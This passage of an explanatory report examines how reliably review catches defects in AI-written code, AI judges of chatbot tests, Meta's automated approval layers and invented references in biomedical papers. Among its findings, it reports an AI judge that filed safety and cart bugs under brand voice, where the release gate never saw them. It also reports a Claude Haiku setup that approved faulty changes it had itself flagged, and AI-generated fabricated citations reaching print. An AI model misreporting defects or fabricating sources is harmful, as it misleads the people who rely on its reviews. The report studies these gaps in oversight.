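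Of the respondents, 35% said they had been less thorough than they wanted in at least half of their recent reviews. Code with subtle mistakes had become more common according to 40% and less common according to 26%. One interviewee described an AI-written change that fixed the intended problem but broke the way nearly everyone viewed their mail, which the team realised only after merging the change. Checking only that the original problem was fixed would not have caught this. The reviewer needed to know which other features depended on the code, or to have a test that covered them.

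### How many real bugs AI reviewers find

Planted errors may be easier to find than natural ones, but a software project's history contains natural bugs that people have confirmed and fixed. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, collected 1,000 of them from 98 open-source projects. Human reviewers had caught half of the bugs before the code was merged, and developers found the other half after they had escaped review. The researchers gave AI reviewers each proposed change and the project as it stood beforehand, without telling them that the change contained a bug. A review counted as a success if one of its five most serious findings described the known bug.

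| Model | Bugs that human reviewers caught | Bugs that escaped human review | Average cost per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.6% | 64.2% | $2.55–3.38 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.6% | 49.0% | $1.50–2.03 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 63.9% | 47.8% | $0.51–0.72 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59.1% | 36.4% | $0.99–1.44 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 43.0% | 23.0% | $0.21–0.26 |

The best AI reviewer would have caught nearly two-thirds of the bugs that people missed. Every model did worse on those bugs than on the ones people had caught, which suggests that the bugs people miss are also harder for AI to find. A team that uses the overlap between human and AI findings to estimate how many bugs remain will therefore tend to underestimate the number.

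Yang and colleagues calculate that people and Claude Opus 5 together would catch 82.1% of the bugs, compared with 71.9% for the model alone. The human contribution to this figure comes from how they built the collection. Half of the bugs were ones that people had caught, so human reviewers score exactly 50%, and the combination can't score less. The collection also contains no bugs that nobody has found.

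The test also includes no changes known to be sound, so it can't measure a false-alarm rate. Claude Opus 5 reported about six findings per change, and usually at most one was the known bug. The others could be real faults, matters of taste or mistakes, and a developer would have to read them all to find out.

Results were up to 25.5% lower on 800 further changes from two very large private code bases. Only 22.8% of the bugs in the private code were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46.1% in the open-source projects, but this difference explained only about a fifth of the gap. Models may also have been trained on some of the public code, and even on some of the later fixes. A company that relies on the open-source results may therefore expect too much from a reviewer of its own code.

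Changes were harder to review when they were large, mixed code with tests and configuration files, or were meant to fix another bug. At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI-written pull requests had become larger and included many more bug fixes, so a catch rate measured on older, smaller changes may overstate how well review works on them. Instructions that encouraged the models to explore the project more thoroughly before reporting improved results by up to 5.8% and cost about 10% more, while using a team of agents improved results by 4.7% at more than five times the cost.

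The developers of Sashiko, an AI reviewer for Linux kernel changes, report a similar result: using Gemini 3.1 Pro, it found 53.6% of the bugs behind 1,000 recent fixes. Human reviewers had missed all of these bugs, so they would score zero on this set however many other bugs they had caught. The result therefore doesn't show that Sashiko is better than human reviewers, though its developers suggest it is in some sense already above the human level.

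### How often developers accept the comments

A comment helps only if a developer acts on it, and estimates of how often that happens vary widely. *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (Lin, Liang and colleagues, 2026) studied replies to CodeRabbit, a popular AI review tool, in 239 projects up to September 2025. Developers accepted 36.4% of the comments, rejected 56.3% and discussed the rest without a clear result. They usually rejected a comment because it was wrong, repeated something already dealt with, fell outside the purpose of the change or conflicted with the project's conventions. Comments about how the code worked were rejected as invalid more often (35.8%) than comments about how easy it was to maintain (25.1%).

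These percentages cover only the 31,073 of 332,693 comments that received a reply. Developers who agree with a comment may fix the code without replying, and those who disagree may ignore it. The acceptance rate for all comments could therefore be anywhere from about 3%, if developers ignored every comment without a reply, to about 94%, if they acted on every one.

A different measure gives a much higher rate. In *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (2026), Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues examined 54,713 comments by Copilot, Cursor and Codex in 341 Python projects. About 71% were "resolved", meaning someone had marked the discussion as closed. When developers explained why they left a comment unresolved, the most common reasons were that the suggestion was incorrect or that the design it criticised was intentional.

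A closed review comment does not prove that anyone fixed the fault. In *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution*, Alenezi (2026) gives the example of a function that should accept only positive quantities. A reviewer reports that it accepts −3. The code's author makes it reject negative numbers, which fixes the reviewer's example, but the function still accepts zero. A later change corrects this and another brings the fault back, yet the comment can remain closed on the review site throughout.

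To see how misleading such signals could be, Alenezi constructed artificial histories of small programs containing 441 reported faults. One simple rule treated a comment as resolved once someone edited the lines it referred to. In 72.9% of the checks made while a fault was still present, this rule wrongly marked the fault as resolved. Real projects may have a very different mix of repairs, so the figure shows only that the signal can fail badly. It would be safer to link each comment to a test that shows the fault and rerun that test whenever the relevant code changes.

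Acceptance also depends on who receives the comments. *iCodeReviewer* (2025) reports on a security review tool that a company used for a week with two product teams. The first team accepted 84% of comments on C and C++ code and 71% on Java, while the second team's acceptance remained low. A team therefore can't assume that another team's rate will apply to it, even for the same tool. An acceptance rate is also at best a kind of precision, and it doesn't measure how many bugs the tool failed to flag.

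### Changes that no person reads

Some companies let low-risk changes go into production without human review. Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*, describe a system called RADAR that had reviewed 535,290 changes and released 331,720 of them. AI-written changes generally have to pass three layers:

1. Fixed rules exclude sensitive code and sources of automated changes without a good record.
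2. A risk model, trained to predict which changes will cause trouble, excludes those above a threshold. For trusted sources, the safer half of changes qualify.
3. A language model reads the change and approves it only if every part fits a list of safe types, such as removing unused code, and its confidence is at least 8 out of 10.

Anything that fails a layer of review goes to a person. Developers reverted RADAR-reviewed changes one-third as often as other changes, and production incidents were one-fiftieth as common among them.

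These figures show that Meta could release many changes this way without a visible rise in problems, but they don't measure what share of faulty changes the language model catches. The first two layers select changes that were unlikely to cause an incident, so incidents might have been rare even if the language model had approved everything that reached it. A blind audit of a random sample of the changes it approves and rejects would measure its contribution. Meta's engineers set the thresholds using past incidents, so a new kind of fault could pass all three layers until it had caused some damage.

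### Notes that the release gate never read

A reviewer can also notice a defect without stopping it. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, found this in tests of an AI agent that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. A program generated test conversations, usually with five to nine customer messages each. A language model then judged whether the agent had understood the customer's intent, kept to the brand's voice and personalised its answers. The model could also write a note about a suspected bug.

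A separate gate failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no reply or broke one of a few fixed rules. The gate had no access to the model's scores or notes.

The gate recorded no failures in 220 conversations, but the model had written a note about a suspected bug in 125 of them. Of these notes, 114 described a problem with the contents of the customer's cart or the step where the customer confirms the order. The model had filed 113 of the 114 under brand voice because its form had no category for such problems.

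In one type of conversation, a customer asks what is in the cart, says they have just realised they are allergic to dairy, and then tells the agent to confirm the order anyway. A safe agent has to check the cart for dairy before placing the order. The model's form had no category for safety problems, so the model filed this one under brand voice too, where a manager looking for serious faults would be unlikely to find it.

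In an earlier set of 381 conversations, the gate did serve its own purpose. It failed 121 of them, always because the agent had not replied. It passed all 144 conversations in which the agent replied but the model noted a problem with quality.

The notes alone aren't enough to calculate a catch rate, because nobody had confirmed that each described a real defect, and the researchers sorted them by keywords. To estimate one, analysts read complete transcripts from other test batches. In one batch they found nine recurring problems, of which the automatic process had recorded two (22%, 95% interval 6% to 55%). In a batch of 100 conversations they confirmed 23 defects, but the gate had flagged none of the conversations. Judging by the conversation numbers, the first batch was part of the second, so the two recorded problems apparently came from a log of the model's low scores and not from the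 gate.

Neither figure is precise, because there were so few defects. Both figures also count distinct problems, whereas a catch rate usually counts defective conversations. A larger sample would not fix the gate, because the gate can't receive the information it needs. The correction for an imperfect judge can't estimate the defect rate here either, because the gate's catch rate and false-alarm rate for poor quality are both zero.

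An obvious but incomplete fix would be to add the missing categories and connect the notes to the gate. If any note were enough to block a conversation, the gate would have failed 57% of the 220. The team would first need people to check a sample of the notes to learn how many are correct and which are serious enough to justify blocking.

A similar gap can occur when the same model writes the comments and makes the decision. *More Effort or a Different Model?* (2026) reports that one configuration of Claude Haiku accepted 28 incorrect code changes in tests, and that it named the defect in 16 of those reviews. The model may have treated those defects as too minor to matter, but the researchers did not determine why it accepted the changes. A team that kept only the decisions would conclude that the model had missed the defect in all 28, and might pay for a reviewer that finds more defects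 when it needed a clearer rule for rejecting changes.

### Invented references in published papers

In scientific publishing, the check that is often missing is a simple one. Editors and peer reviewers read a paper for its argument and methods, and may not look up every work it cites. Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues measured one result of this in a letter to *The Lancet* in May 2026. They examined 2,471,758 biomedical papers in an open collection from January 2023 to 18 February 2026. According to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026), the share citing at least one work that did not exist grew quickly:

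| Period | Papers with an invented reference |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 in 2,828 |
| 2025 | 1 in 458 |
| First seven weeks of 2026 | 1 in 277 |

The 12-fold rise reported in headlines refers to the number of invented references per 10,000 papers. According to Practical Neurology, this number grew from about 4 in 2023 to 51.3 in the last quarter of 2025 and 56.9 in early 2026. Most of the affected papers (91%) had only one or two invented references, but 246 had three or more. Review articles, which researchers often use as a guide to the literature, had a 57% higher rate than other papers.

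According to the letter's opening, reprinted in beSpacific's *Fabricated citations*, the invented references are often correctly formatted and attributed to real researchers, with plausible dates. A peer reviewer who only reads the reference list has little reason to suspect them. Looking up the titles would expose many of them, and a commentary on the findings recommends that journals add automatic checks.

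The audit itself depended on an automatic check. Of 125.6 million references, it kept the 97.1 million that had an identifier from PubMed, the main index of biomedical papers. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* reports that 4,046 of these, or about one in 24,000, were likely fake. The researchers used AI to separate fabrications from differences in format, such as shortened titles. That step is essential, as İlter's mistaken first count shows.

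The letter's audit measured the precision of its method but not its catch rate, so the true number of fabricated references may be higher. The audit also left out the 23% of references without a PubMed identifier (HealthDay, 2026). An invented work has no PubMed record of its own, so the excluded references may well contain a larger share of fabrications than those checked. The trend is more reliable than the exact level, provided the method worked about equally well on papers from different years.

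The audit also can't show who or what invented the references. It lists careless use of AI, deliberate misconduct and "paper mills", businesses that sell fake research, as possible causes. The sharp rise after language models came into wide use makes AI a likely contributor, but a paper's reference list doesn't record how its authors produced it.

### What incident records leave out

Published papers show only the invented references that got through review. If a peer reviewer notices one and the author removes it, or the journal rejects the paper, the published literature has no record of it. A tenfold rise in published invented references could mean that authors submit ten times as many and reviewers catch the same share as before. It could also mean that the number submitted rose less than tenfold and that reviewers, with more papers to read, now miss a larger share.

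Individual scandals are even harder to interpret, because the number of reviewed outputs is usually unknown too. Suppose two publishers have each had to withdraw ten AI-assisted reports. If one had released 1,000 reports and the other 100,000, their known escape rates would be 1% and 0.01%. Even with those totals, nobody could tell how well either review worked. A review that let ten defects through could have caught 990 of 1,000, a 99% catch rate, or none of ten.

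The defects that become public are also unrepresentative of those that review misses. Anyone with access to a library catalogue can check whether a cited work exists, so readers and journalists can expose invented references. Recognising a wrong conclusion drawn from a real source takes an expert, and often more time than anyone will spend. Errors in private material, such as a patient's record or an internal forecast, may never reach anyone who could report them. A collection of public incidents will therefore contain many invented references even if other faults are more common or do more harm.

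The number of known incidents can also rise because more people are looking for them. Presumably, most of the invented references that Topaz and colleagues found in their audit were already in print but had not been reported.

An incident still proves that a kind of defect can get through every check in a particular process, and the details often indicate which check would have stopped it. The change that broke the display of mail needed a test of the surrounding features, the notes about customers' carts needed to be connected to the gate, and the invented references needed to be looked up. A team can add such a check after a single case, without knowing how common the fault is.

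Code review leaves a fuller record of catches and misses than review in most fields, because developers keep the reviewers' comments. Of the bugs Yang and colleagues collected for their test, people had caught 49.7% before merging and 50.3% after. The researchers filtered the two groups differently, and neither group includes bugs that are still in the code, so the split does not measure the share of bugs that review catches.
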